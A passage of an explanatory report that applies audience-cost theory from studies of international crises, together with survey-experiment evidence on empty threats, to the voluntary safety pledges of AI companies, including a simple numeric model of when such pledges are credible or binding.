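# Audience Costs and the Public Safety Pledges of AI Companies

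## The idea of an audience cost and the pledges it is applied to

An audience cost is the extra penalty a leader faces for committing to something in public and then backing down, compared with never having committed. The term comes from the study of international crises. A president who threatens war on television and then does nothing may lose support at home, and an adversary who knows this has some reason to believe the threat. Political scientists have argued for three decades about how large audience costs are and how often they affect what leaders do.

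Since 2023, AI companies and their chief executives have also made public commitments, promising to test their models for dangers before release and, in the extreme case, not to build a model at all. In this report, a pledge is any public statement by an AI company or its leader that it will, or will not, do something for the sake of safety. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, call voluntary commitments central to AI governance. Yet in July 2024, a year after the first large set of pledges, the United States still had no binding rules to make companies follow through, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. If no one enforces a safety pledge, can the prospect of embarrassment make a company keep it?

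A pledge that is easy to keep today may become much harder to keep within two years. The think tank CNAS (2025) expects the voluntary arrangements under which AI labs share information with the US government to prove insufficient, because the costs of being transparent will rise. The embarrassment of breaking a pledge would also have to grow if it is to keep companies to their word.

### Cheap talk, tied hands and sunk costs

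People who don't mean a statement of intent can usually make it as easily as people who do. Suppose a man tells a stranger on a train that he is going to run a marathon in April. The stranger learns very little from this, because the man loses nothing by saying it and nothing by abandoning the plan. Such a statement is called cheap talk.

Now suppose he tells everyone at his office instead. If he runs, he loses nothing by having told them. If he drops out in February, his colleagues will keep bringing it up until the summer. He has tied his hands, which means making a commitment believable by ensuring he will be worse off if he breaks it later. Or he might tell nobody and pay a coach a non-refundable fee of several hundred pounds. He loses that money whether he runs or not, but he probably wouldn't have spent it if he didn't intend to run. The payment is a sunk-cost signal, which makes an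 intention believable because he has given up something now that he can't recover whatever happens later.

The political scientist James Fearon drew this distinction for states in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), with public threats as the standard case of tying hands and the mobilisation of troops as the standard (if impure) case of sinking costs. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) restates it in terms of when a state incurs a cost and whether the cost depends on what the state does next. A state incurs sunk costs at once, whatever it does next. It incurs tied-hands costs, which include audience costs, later and only if it goes back on its word. Quek calls the other two combinations installment costs (future costs that fall due in any case, like the upkeep of a foreign base) and reducible costs (incurred at once, but partly recoverable by keeping one's word).

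CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four categories to AI in an October 2023 brief called *Decoding Intentions*. It classed public commitments to test and evaluate AI models as tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. The first classification assumes that somebody will penalize a company for breaking its public promise. Otherwise the promise is cheap talk.

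The size of an audience cost may also matter. In Quek's experiments, a tied-hands signal with a low cost was no more credible than one with no cost, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. If that carries over to companies, a pledge that would cause only mild embarrassment if broken may be about as credible as one that would cause none.

Cheap talk isn't always worthless, though. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, grants that a threat without direct costs sometimes cannot change anyone's mind when the states are bitter adversaries, but he lists several ways in which costless diplomacy might still inform. One, due to the political scientist Anne Sartori, is that states avoid bluffing because they want to keep a reputation for honest bargaining. Trager's earlier model, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), lets a threatened state respond by arming or finding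 new allies, as well as by giving in or standing firm, and in that setting cheap talk can shift what states believe about each other. So a listener could still learn something from a pledge that carries no audience cost, but an account of audience costs would not explain how.

### From Schelling to Fearon

The logic of tying one's own hands goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, the version political scientists usually cite. His main example is a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will go no higher than $16,000. Simply saying so is not much use, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $16,001, the house would cost him $21,001, more than he thinks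 it is worth, so his refusal to go higher is no longer a bluff. A seller who can see the bet may as well take the $16,000.

Schelling then pointed out that the buyer doesn't need the bet if he can stake his reputation instead. A loud declaration may be enough if paying more would damage his prestige intolerably, everyone would find out, and the seller understands all this. He thought governments did something similar. Their representatives often seem to make public statements before a negotiation to stir up opinion at home, so that they can't concede even if they want to.

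According to Schelling, the device works only if the audience knows both the opening position and the final outcome. It can also fail if the seller finds the third party and pays him a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Schelling noted that bets with many different people would make this much harder. By the same reasoning, an electorate is harder to buy off than a single friend, regulator or large investor.

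Fearon gave the idea its standard form in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), where the domestic political penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. He concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states because they have stronger domestic audiences.

### What counts as an audience cost

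An audience cost is defined by comparing two leaders for whom events end the same way. One makes a public commitment and then backs down, while the other never makes the commitment. The audience cost is the additional penalty the first leader suffers. The short definition in Tomz (2007), *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, is the domestic penalty for making foreign threats and then backing down, which leaves the second leader implicit. The everyday sense of the term, roughly "the public gets angry with a leader who backs down", is too loose because it also omits the comparison.

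Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, designed a survey experiment of this kind. His respondents read about a country that invades its neighbour. Half read that the US president stayed out of it, and the other half read that he threatened to use force and then did not. The invader takes over its neighbour in both versions, and respondents were assigned to the versions at random, so a difference in disapproval between the two groups has to come from the empty threat.

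The same subtraction works for a company. Suppose two otherwise identical AI developers each release a powerful model without outside safety testing. One had publicly promised such testing, and the other had never mentioned it. The first loses 10,000 customers over the release and the second loses 8,000, so the audience cost is 2,000 customers. The other 8,000 who left the first company were angry about the lack of outside testing and, on this reckoning, would have left even if it had promised nothing. News coverage of a backlash will usually report something like the 10,000, because an identical company that made no promise rarely exists outside an experiment.

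The difference may not be positive. Tomz notes that some scholars expect it to be about zero, either because citizens understand that bluffing can be sensible or because they care only about how the crisis turned out. Others expect an audience *benefit*, with the public giving a leader credit for trying before conceding. Similarly, a company that promised outside testing and completed half of it could plausibly be judged more favorably than one that never tried.

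A pledge has two audiences, the punishing audience and the observer. The punishing audience is whoever can punish the speaker for breaking the pledge. For a president that means voters, and for a company it might mean customers, investors, staff or officials. The observer is whoever the speaker wants to convince. In a crisis this is the adversary, and for an AI pledge it is a rival company, a government or the public. In the classic crisis the two audiences are in different countries, but with AI pledges they can overlap, as when a government secures a promise and is also the body best placed to punish a breach.

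### Where AI companies make their pledges

The first large set of pledges came through the White House on 21 July 2023, when President Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments they made, beginning with internal and external security testing before release. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The law firm Jones Day described the July commitments as non-binding in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023).

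The second set dates from 21 May 2024, the first day of a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to publish documents explaining how they would measure severe risks, and said they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep those risks below set thresholds. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

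The companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, in which each company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will then apply. Some companies already had one, including OpenAI, which had adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023.

Companies also make less formal pledges. Chief executives describe their companies' safety practices when legislators question them, as Sam Altman of OpenAI did before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Press releases also contain promises. In the British announcement from Seoul, OpenAI's Anna Makanju said the company remained committed to working with other labs and with governments to ensure that AI is safe. Executives also make promises in interviews, often spontaneously, and their companies may never put these in writing.

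People who welcomed the Seoul commitments differed in how they expected them to work. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, hoped that they would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety. That comes close to an audience-cost argument, since the commitments would give the audience a standard to apply. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the companies' promises to halt dangerous models but added that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

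### What has to hold for embarrassment to work

An audience cost can make an AI pledge believable only if six conditions hold. If any of them fails, the pledge becomes closer to cheap talk.

1. The pledge is clear enough for people to see when the company has broken it. This is harder with AI than with an ultimatum. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) makes the point that AI work is often complex and difficult to evaluate, and suggests that it may be more useful to ask how outsiders can judge a developer's trustworthiness in general than how to make its commitments credible.

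2. An audience notices the breach. Schelling's demand for publicity applies here, and much of what a company promises (how it tests a model, how it guards its files) takes place out of public view. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

3. The audience dislikes the inconsistency itself. Disliking the untested model is not enough, because a company that never promised anything would face the same dislike. There may even be a temptation to forgive. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, who apply the theory to promises by the US government not to use powerful AI against other countries, doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking such a promise if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. Customers who get a better model sooner are in a rather similar position.

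4. The audience can punish, and severely enough. Patell and Guest put the threshold at the gain from breaking the promise: if the penalty is smaller than that, a speaker with bad intentions can make the promise, wait for the moment when breaking it pays, and then break it.

5. The speaker foresees the punishment. A backlash that takes a chief executive by surprise may influence the next decision, but it had no influence on this one.

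6. The observer knows all this. Tomz makes the requirement explicit for crises, where both the challenger and the defender need to appreciate the risk of a domestic outcry. There is some evidence that real decision-makers do read signals in this way: Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that tied hands and sunk costs both shaped their assessments of resolve. Those politicians were judging a foreign state, however. A rival AI lab would have to draw the same inference about a competitor, and might have to bet its own release schedule on it.

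## How a public promise could bind its maker

The prospect of embarrassment matters only if it changes what speakers do or what observers conclude. Fearon's 1994 model describes how it could do both in a crisis between two states. The same reasoning applies to a company, and a version simple enough to work out by hand gives a rough estimate of how large the penalty for a broken pledge would have to be.

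### Fearon's model of a crisis

In Fearon's model, two states want the same prize, such as a piece of territory. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate by holding out in public a little longer. If either leader attacks, the countries go to war, which harms both. If one leader backs down, the other takes the prize, and the leader who backed down incurs an audience cost that grows with the length of the confrontation. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, restates the model and notes that Fearon made this cost rise linearly for simplicity. Theorists' explanations for why backing down would hurt a leader include wounded national honour, a lower chance of re-election and a loss of credibility.

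Each leader knows how much his own country would lose in a war, after allowing for what it might win, but can only guess how much the other side would lose. A leader who could fight with little loss would like to win the prize just by saying so, but a leader who dreads war would say the same thing.

The rising audience cost changes this. Suppose that a war would cost each country 12, that leader A's audience cost rises by 3 a week, and that leader B's rises by 2. A would rather back down than fight for the first four weeks, but after that backing down would cost him more than the war. B reaches the same point only after six weeks. If both leaders know all this, B can see that A will stop being willing to yield at week four, when B will have to back down at a cost of 8 or fight at a cost of 12. B may as well give up the prize on the first day, when doing so costs him nothing, and so A wins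 because his audience cost rises faster.

Crises last longer when leaders don't know each other's war costs. Keep the same audience costs, let the prize be worth 12, and suppose each side thinks the other's war cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. A leader who dreads war now has a reason to hold out for a while, because the other leader may dread it too and quit first. For waiting to be worthwhile, the chance of that has to make up for the growing penalty he will pay if he ends up quitting himself. In Özyurt's algebra, the rival has to be quitting at a rate of at least

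c / (v + ct)

where v is the value of the prize, c is the weekly rise in the waiting leader's own audience cost, and t is the number of weeks since the crisis began. On the first day this comes to 3/12 for A, so A will wait only if B is backing down at a rate of about one in four per week. B will wait if A is backing down at a rate of one in six.

With these numbers, the model has a horizon of four weeks, after which neither side will back down. A's audience cost has reached 12 by then, so he never yields if a war would cost him less than 12, which has a 60% probability. If a war would cost him more, he has already quit. B's audience cost has reached only 8, so the chance that he never yields is 40%. B gives up the prize in about 52% of these crises, including 20% in which he does so at once. A gives it up in about 24%, and the remaining 24% end in war.

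Fearon found that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. More surprisingly, he also found that visible differences in military strength, or in how much each side cares about the prize, have no direct effect once the crisis has begun, because both leaders took those differences into account when they decided whether to start.

### Revealing resolve and creating it

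The audience cost has two effects in this example. One is signalling, which means that each side learns about the other. Before the crisis, A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will never yield. His estimate rises to 50% as soon as B declines to give up on the first day, to 75% after two weeks and to certainty after four, because B would probably have given up earlier if he dreaded war. B's view of war does not change during this time.

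The other effect is lock-in, which changes what the speaker will do. Suppose A would lose 10 by going to war. Before the crisis, he would much rather have given up the prize than fought for it. After four weeks of public confrontation, he would lose 12 by backing down, so he fights, even though war is no better for him than before. Tomz uses a much shorter game, in which one leader issues a challenge, the other resists, and the challenger must then fight or back down. The challenge is credible if backing down would be worse for the challenger than war. Trager (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, argues from survey experiments that audience costs can be large enough for a president to prefer fighting a war he will not win.

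According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, scholars of international relations often confused commitment with signalling until Fearon's 1997 article separated them. Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, draws a similar line between a threat that the speaker would carry out and a threat that the opponent believes. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, he would not have fought if the French had resisted, but the French thought he probably would, so they did not resist. In 1939 Britain and France were willing to fight, but this did not prevent war.

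Signalling and lock-in also depend on different comparisons. A leader decides whether to make a threat partly by comparing how he would fare if he backed down with how he would fare if he stayed out, and this comparison defines an audience cost. Once he has made the threat, he decides whether to carry it out by comparing backing down with fighting. Ashworth and Ramsay (2019), in *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, point out that scholars often treat these comparisons as interchangeable, and they ask which punishments would serve citizens best.

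Fearon suggested that citizens would want to commit themselves to punishing a leader who escalates and then backs down. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz questioned why voters would punish a leader for getting caught bluffing, since bluffing is sometimes the best strategy. In Ashworth and Ramsay's model, citizens do best if they always treat a leader who stays out of a crisis better than one who starts it and then settles. Whether they should also treat a leader who goes to war better than one who settles depends on the status quo and on how costly the war would be. Sensible citizens might therefore discourage leaders from bluffing without locking them into carrying out their threats.

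### Paying now or paying later

Fearon's 1997 article compares tying hands with sinking costs. A sunk cost can't affect a leader's choice between fighting and backing down, because the money is gone either way. It can only show that he was already willing to fight. Slantchev suggests American nuclear missiles in Western Europe during the Cold War as a possible example. They would have made no difference to the outcome of an all-out nuclear war, but they were expensive to install and maintain, and the United States may have paid for them mainly to show that it meant to defend Europe.

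In Fearon's 1997 models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. A resolved leader who sinks costs spends just enough that an unresolved leader wouldn't find it worth copying him. Spending more would be wasteful, and spending less would leave the opponent in doubt, so leaders send the full signal or none. A leader who ties his hands creates an audience cost high enough that he will fight if the opponent resists.

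Leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs. If the opponent gives way, a leader with tied hands has spent nothing, while a leader who sank costs has lost the money. But tying hands also creates a greater risk of war, because more leaders are tempted to make a threat that requires no spending if it works, and they have to fight if it fails.

Fearon admitted that the absence of bluffing in the model was puzzling, because the logic behind it doesn't seem to hold in every real crisis. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offers one possible answer. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens next, but it also improves the chance of winning a war, so it sinks costs and ties hands at once. Bluffing becomes possible again in a model with both features.

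Many leaders may be unable to create a large enough audience cost. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) concludes that a state in this position does better by sinking costs if situations that would tempt it to bluff arise often enough. If that holds for companies, an AI developer that expects only mild embarrassment from breaking a pledge might convince more people by spending money on safety testing up front.

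Small audience costs can still give a leader bargaining leverage. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2013), in *Limited Audience Costs in International Crises*, find that this leverage can reduce the risk of war even when the opponent learns nothing new about the leader. Schelling's house buyer had this kind of leverage, because his bet held him to his offer even though the seller learned nothing from it about how much he valued the house. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2009), in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, had already shown that public commitments can give leverage when neither side has private information.

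A larger audience cost isn't always an advantage, though. In Fearon's 1994 model, a state always gains from being more sensitive to audience costs. Özyurt shows that this can reverse if some leaders are stubborn and will never back down, however damaging a war would be, perhaps because they are sure that nobody at home would ratify a concession. An ordinary leader can then bluff by acting stubborn. The leader with the weaker audience can do this more convincingly. Ordinary leaders with weaker audiences back down at a faster rate, as B did in the example above, so each week he holds out is stronger evidence that he is stubborn.

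The stronger audience is an advantage in Özyurt's model only if

v / w > z / (1 − z)

where v is the value of the prize, w is the cost of war and z is the chance that a leader is stubborn. For a prize worth half the cost of the war, a stronger audience becomes a handicap once that chance passes one in three. The harm comes from how fast the audience cost grows. A leader whose audience cost is higher by a fixed amount from the first day, and then grows at the same rate as his rival's, is always better off.

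### A company pledge in numbers

A company making a safety pledge faces a simpler decision than a leader in a crisis, because it doesn't have to outlast an opponent. Suppose it can promise never to release a model without outside safety testing. The promise earns it goodwill worth 12, perhaps through new customers or officials who are more willing to listen. Keeping the promise costs a careful company 5, because it already does most of the necessary work, and costs a hasty company 30. Outsiders can't tell the two kinds of company apart. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

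If the audience cost is 10, the careful company pledges and keeps its word, for a net gain of 7. The hasty company also pledges but breaks its word. Even after incurring the audience cost, it ends up 2 better off than if it had made no pledge. Since both kinds of company make the pledge, observers cannot use it to tell them apart.

If the audience cost rises to 15, the hasty company would lose 3 by pledging and breaking its word, and 18 by pledging and keeping it, so it doesn't pledge. The careful company still gains 7. Anyone who hears the pledge can conclude that the company making it is careful, and neither company incurs the audience cost.

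The result for an audience cost of 10 is a little too bleak, because it assumes that outsiders keep giving goodwill worth 12 for a pledge from which they learn nothing. Suppose instead that half of all companies are careful, and that goodwill is proportional to the chance that a company making the pledge is careful. If every hasty company pledged, a pledge would earn only 6, which is less than the audience cost of breaking it, so bluffing wouldn't be worthwhile. If no hasty company pledged, a pledge would earn 12, and bluffing would be worthwhile again. In equilibrium, one hasty company in five pledges. Five in six of the companies making the pledge are then careful, and goodwill is worth 10, which equals the audience cost. Outsiders therefore learn something from the pledge, but a sixth of the companies that make it will break it.

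So far, the audience cost has served only to distinguish careful companies from hasty ones. But a careful company's circumstances can change after it makes a pledge. Suppose a rival releases a better model, so that waiting for outside testers would now mean losing months of sales, and the cost of keeping the pledge rises from 5 to 30. The company has already received the goodwill from pledging, so it only has to compare 30 with the audience cost. If the audience cost is 15, it breaks the pledge, even though outsiders were right to infer that it was careful when it made the pledge. If the audience cost is 40, it keeps the pledge, though it probably regrets making it.

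All of this assumes that somebody is sure to notice a breach. If the chance of that is only 60%, an audience cost of 15 becomes an expected cost of 9 (0.6 × 15), which is less than the 12 that the pledge earns. The hasty company then goes back to making the pledge and breaking it, for an average gain of 3. An audience cost of 15 deters it only if the chance of detection is above 80%. Once the careful company's costs have risen to 30, an audience cost of 40 makes it keep its pledge only if the chance of detection is above 75%.

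There are therefore two thresholds, where the expected cost is the audience cost multiplied by the chance that the audience notices:

- To inform, the expected cost of breaking a pledge must exceed the reward for making it.
- To bind, the expected cost must exceed what the company would save by breaking the pledge when the time comes.

Either threshold can be the higher one. If the hasty company lost 9 instead of 30 by keeping the pledge, an audience cost of 10 would be enough to make it keep the pledge. Both kinds of company would then pledge and have their models tested, even though outsiders still couldn't tell them apart.

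Making the penalty as large as possible can put off careful companies as well as careless ones, so companies may avoid the pledges that would bind them most tightly. Suppose a careful company sees a one-in-three chance, before it pledges, that its cost of keeping the pledge will jump from 5 to 30. With an audience cost of 40, it would keep its word in either case, at an average cost of about 13. That is more than the goodwill is worth, so it doesn't pledge. With an audience cost of 15, it would break its word if the cost of keeping it jumped. Its average cost would then be about 8, which is less than the goodwill is worth, so it pledges.

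Lock-in also has a different moral significance for safety pledges than for threats of war. In a crisis, the main danger of tying hands is that lock-in can leave a state fighting a war it would rather have avoided, whereas a safety pledge is meant to lock its maker in. Patell and Guest therefore reverse Fearon's definition. Fearon's leaders tie their hands by creating a penalty for backing down, while in their version a state creates a penalty for trampling on its adversaries. Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs could restrain a state with an overwhelming lead in AI, because the gains from exploiting that lead could look enormous and other countries' disapproval might hardly matter to it. They expect some audience cost to remain, but probably too little to make the promise credible on its own. A company has less to gain than such a state, but its temptation to break a pledge can also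 grow much faster than the penalty.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a formal model of AI races in which developers can commit to safety. A rival or an outside institution can slow down a developer that commits and then acts unsafely, while developers that never committed go unpunished. This arrangement led to socially beneficial outcomes in all the short races the researchers considered, but they assumed from the start that somebody could impose the penalty.

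*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a race model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and predicts that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. The heads of six AI and chip companies signed the accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, with the US president in September 2026. The accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so the public could easily miss a breach that an auditor had found.

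## What survey experiments found about empty threats

The largest audience costs rarely show up in the historical record. A leader who can see that dropping a threat would ruin him will usually carry it out or avoid making it. Leaders who do back down tend to be those who expect to get away with it. This problem is known as strategic selection. Trager and Lynn Vavreck, drawing on an argument by Kenneth Schultz, point out that an estimate from real crises would have to account for what each president expected to lose by backing down, which is very hard to measure.

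Suppose that 100 leaders have each threatened a war they would now rather avoid. Backing down would lower public approval by 30 points for 80 of them and by 2 points for the other 20. The 80 go to war and the 20 back down. A historian who studies the 20 finds an average loss of 2 points, but if all 100 had backed down, the average would have been about 24. He might conclude that audience costs are trivial, even though they are the reason 80 countries went to war.

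The same thing could happen in a study of AI companies. If companies break only the pledges that nobody cares about, the backlash against broken pledges will look mild, even if the penalty for breaking the others would have been severe.

Audience costs are also hard to measure by comparing real crises that presidents entered with those they avoided. Presidents probably make more threats when more is at stake, so the public might react differently to the two kinds of crisis even if nobody minded an empty threat.

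A survey experiment avoids both difficulties because the researcher randomly chooses which respondents read about an empty threat. The president in the story is fictional, so he has not weighed the penalty beforehand.

### Tomz's experiment

Tomz's 2007 article provided the first direct evidence of audience costs. In 2004 he surveyed 1,127 American adults using the kind of scenario described earlier, in which the president either stays out of a foreign invasion or makes an empty threat, and the invader wins either way.

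Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 22 points. The scholars who had expected no penalty were wrong, at least in this scenario.

Tomz also wrote versions in which the president went further before giving up. A president who both threatened and displayed military force was penalized no more than one who only threatened it. When the president had used force and lives had been lost, the penalty rose to as much as 32 points.

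The 32 points may not be purely an audience cost. In the version where the president stayed out, no Americans went into combat, so the two stories no longer end the same way. Some respondents may have been angry that people had died for nothing, and might have been just as angry at a president who sent troops without first threatening to.

The penalty was larger when respondents read that American interests were not at stake. A president who stays out while American interests are in danger is probably unpopular already, so an empty threat alienates fewer people. Tomz found audience costs throughout the population, but they were larger among politically active citizens, who have the most influence over government policy. A company's staff and the officials who deal with it might likewise mind a broken pledge more than the average customer does, though Tomz's survey can't show that.

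In a follow-up with 347 people, 58% disapproved of the president after an empty threat, compared with 32% after he stayed out. Tomz also asked respondents for their reasons. Of the 87 answers he could classify, 72% (from about 63 people) cited the president's inconsistency. He took this as preliminary evidence that citizens care about the international reputation of their country or its leader. But people often don't know why they hold an opinion, and later experiments used different methods to separate dislike of the inconsistency from dislike of the policy.

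### Vague threats and specific ones

In Fearon's model, a leader can raise his audience cost step by step before any fighting starts. Tomz's result for displays of force suggested that real presidents can't do this, because the penalty stayed the same until fighting began. Trager and Vavreck suspected that a president could still control the penalty through his choice of words.

A survey experiment in late 2006 asked about 10,400 Americans to judge a president's response when one country invaded a smaller one. Some respondents read that he had made a vague threat, saying the United States would "not tolerate" the invasion. Others read that he had made a specific one, saying the US military would protect the smaller country. In both cases he then did nothing. Approval of his handling of the crisis was 40% if he had stayed out from the start. It was 15 points lower after the vague threat (25%)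 and 24 points lower after the specific one (16%).

The penalties were 21 and 36 points when measured by disapproval, the measure Tomz's survey used. These differ from the approval figures because respondents could also say they neither approved nor disapproved.

If a similar pattern holds for companies, a developer that says it takes safety seriously and then releases an untested model would lose less than one that had promised a particular test and skipped it. That would give developers a reason to keep their statements vague.

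Trager and Vavreck's second experiment, run with 2,500 people in October 2008, covered every way the crisis could end and always used the specific threat. In the two versions that ended in war, respondents read that the campaign lasted a year and killed more than 4,000 American troops.

| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Threatened, fought and won | 55% |
| Threatened, fought and lost | 40% |
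| Stayed out | 35% |
| Threatened and backed down | 24% |

Approval was highest when the threat worked and the foreign government withdrew, but the difference from approval after a successful war was small enough to be due to chance.

These figures are the main evidence that lock-in is possible. A president who has made a specific threat does 16 points better with the public by losing a war than by backing down. But the audience cost accounts for only 11 of those points. The other 5 arise because respondents rated a president who lost a war slightly higher than one who stayed out, and that difference could be chance.

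If respondents had thought much worse of a president who lost 4,000 troops for nothing, backing down might have been better for him despite the audience cost. Keeping a safety pledge may also annoy a company's customers, who have to wait longer for a better model.

The audience cost was 11 points in the second experiment, less than half the 24 points in the first. Trager and Vavreck advise against comparing the two surveys directly because the crisis descriptions differed slightly. But if such small differences can change the result this much, the experiments are much better evidence that audience costs exist than of how large they are.

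The president's party made no measurable difference to the basic audience cost. Similarly, *Is There a Trump Effect*, an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition, found that Republicans and Democrats imposed equal costs on Donald Trump. The president's party mattered more when presidents kept their word and went to war. Disapproval was then 15 points higher for Republican presidents, mostly because respondents were harsher on Republicans who lost.

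### The same experiment in seven countries

Most of this evidence comes from Americans, who live in an unusually powerful country and may have unusual views about military threats. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States* (Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues, 2024) reports on four well-known international relations experiments run in seven democracies. The researchers surveyed about 3,000 people in each country in early 2023, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not pick the most flattering results afterwards.

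One of the four was a version of the audience-cost experiment that Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger published in 2016. The researchers changed the leader's title to suit each country and left out his party. Respondents rated the leader on a seven-point scale. The online supplement to *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* gives the results.

| Sample | Audience cost, in points on a seven-point scale |
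|---|---|
| Germany | 0.91 |
| Brazil | 0.87 |
| Israel | 0.75 |
| Japan | 0.65 |
| United States | 0.64 |
| Nigeria | 0.52 |
| India | 0.29 |
| All seven countries | 0.66 |
| Original American study | 1.36 |

The leader lost support in all seven countries, and none of the results is likely to be due to chance. The combined figure comes from a meta-analysis covering 14,183 people, a weighted average that accounts for how precise each estimate is and how much the countries differ. A loss of 0.66 points is about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary, so many respondents who read about an empty threat still rated the leader higher than many who read that he stayed out.

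According to the supplement, about 85% of the variation between the seven countries' estimates reflects real differences rather than sampling error. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the effect ran in the same direction everywhere, and they did not design the study to explain why Germans punished the leader more than Indians did. A preference for using military force, which they had expected to matter, made little difference to the overall audience cost.

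Online samples don't perfectly represent a country's population, so the researchers calculated how different the population would have to be from the sample for the effect to vanish. In all seven countries, the gap would have to be larger than the one between the American public and the people who take surveys on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Every country in the study was a democracy, so the results don't show whether citizens of authoritarian states would react the same way.

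The new American result was less than half the size of the original one. The original study compared only 451 people, but its margin of error is too small to explain the whole gap. Striking results are easier to publish, so first estimates of an effect are often too high. According to the supplement, the war in Ukraine could also have made Americans less willing to stay out of a conflict like the one in the story. If so, a president who stayed out without making a threat would have been less popular, and an empty threat would have caused a smaller drop in approval.

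### What respondents assume about the crisis

Respondents fill in details that a short scenario leaves out. Those who read that the president threatened war may assume that he had a good reason, perhaps intelligence reports that the invasion endangered the United States, while those who read that he stayed out may assume that the invasion hardly mattered. The first group would then be angrier when the invader won, even if they had no objection to empty threats, so some of Tomz's 16 points would reflect disapproval of inaction in what sounded like a more serious crisis.

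Random assignment ensures that the two groups contain similar people, but the groups may still imagine different crises, as Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey argue in *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (2015). The published version, *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018), reports that only 14% of the scenario-based experiments it reviewed showed any awareness of this problem.

The researchers tested the objection on a different question, whether Americans are less willing to attack a democracy. In July 2015, 3,080 people read about a country that was building nuclear weapons. Half read that it was a democracy and half that it was not. The researchers then asked them what the country had been like ten years earlier. People who had read that it was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly white and Christian, and an ally of the United States. The two groups' beliefs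 about the country differed on all ten background characteristics in the survey, so any of these could have affected their willingness to attack.

Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They asked people to think about the situation in the abstract, which made almost no difference. *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments* (2023) gives a possible reason. In samples from Brazil, China, Sweden, Japan and Ukraine, about 20% of respondents pictured specific countries despite similar instructions.
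- They stated some of the background facts, such as whether the country was an American ally. This brought the groups closer together on those facts and on closely related ones, but not on the rest.
- They wrote a story in which chance decided whether the country was a democracy. An army officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. In one version she dies and the army seizes power, and in the other she is hit in the shoulder and democracy survives. This worked best, because readers could not infer much about a country from the path of a bullet.

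The third remedy made the estimated effect of democracy slightly larger and left the conclusion unchanged. This is reassuring about that experiment, but it does not show whether the findings of audience-cost experiments would hold after the same correction, or whether their estimates are too high or too low.

Tomz's scenarios already included a partial remedy, since respondents read whether American interests were at stake. A stronger test might describe a president who records a threat for the evening news and then has second thoughts. In one version the recording airs before he can stop it, and in the other a power failure keeps it off the air and nobody hears of it. The president's character and information would be the same in both.

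How much the objection matters depends on the research question. Dafoe and colleagues accept that background assumptions are not a problem for a study of how people react to the *presentation* of a fact. Real voters also draw conclusions from a president's threats. If he backs down, they may turn against him because they dislike inconsistency, or because the threat made them more worried about the invasion and they blame him for doing nothing. Either way, he has lost their support because he made the threat and backed down.

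The same could happen to an AI company that promises outside safety testing. Customers might conclude from the promise that untested models are dangerous, which might make them angrier about an untested release. The company would lose those customers even if none of them cared about broken promises as such. But real customers have other sources of information about AI risks, so they probably infer less from a company's promise than survey respondents do from a few sentences about an imaginary crisis.

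Respondents might also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Mummolo and Peterson tested this in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* by repeating five earlier experiments with more than 12,000 people and telling some of them what the researchers were trying to show. Telling them this did not change the results.

### From disapproval to lost votes and customers

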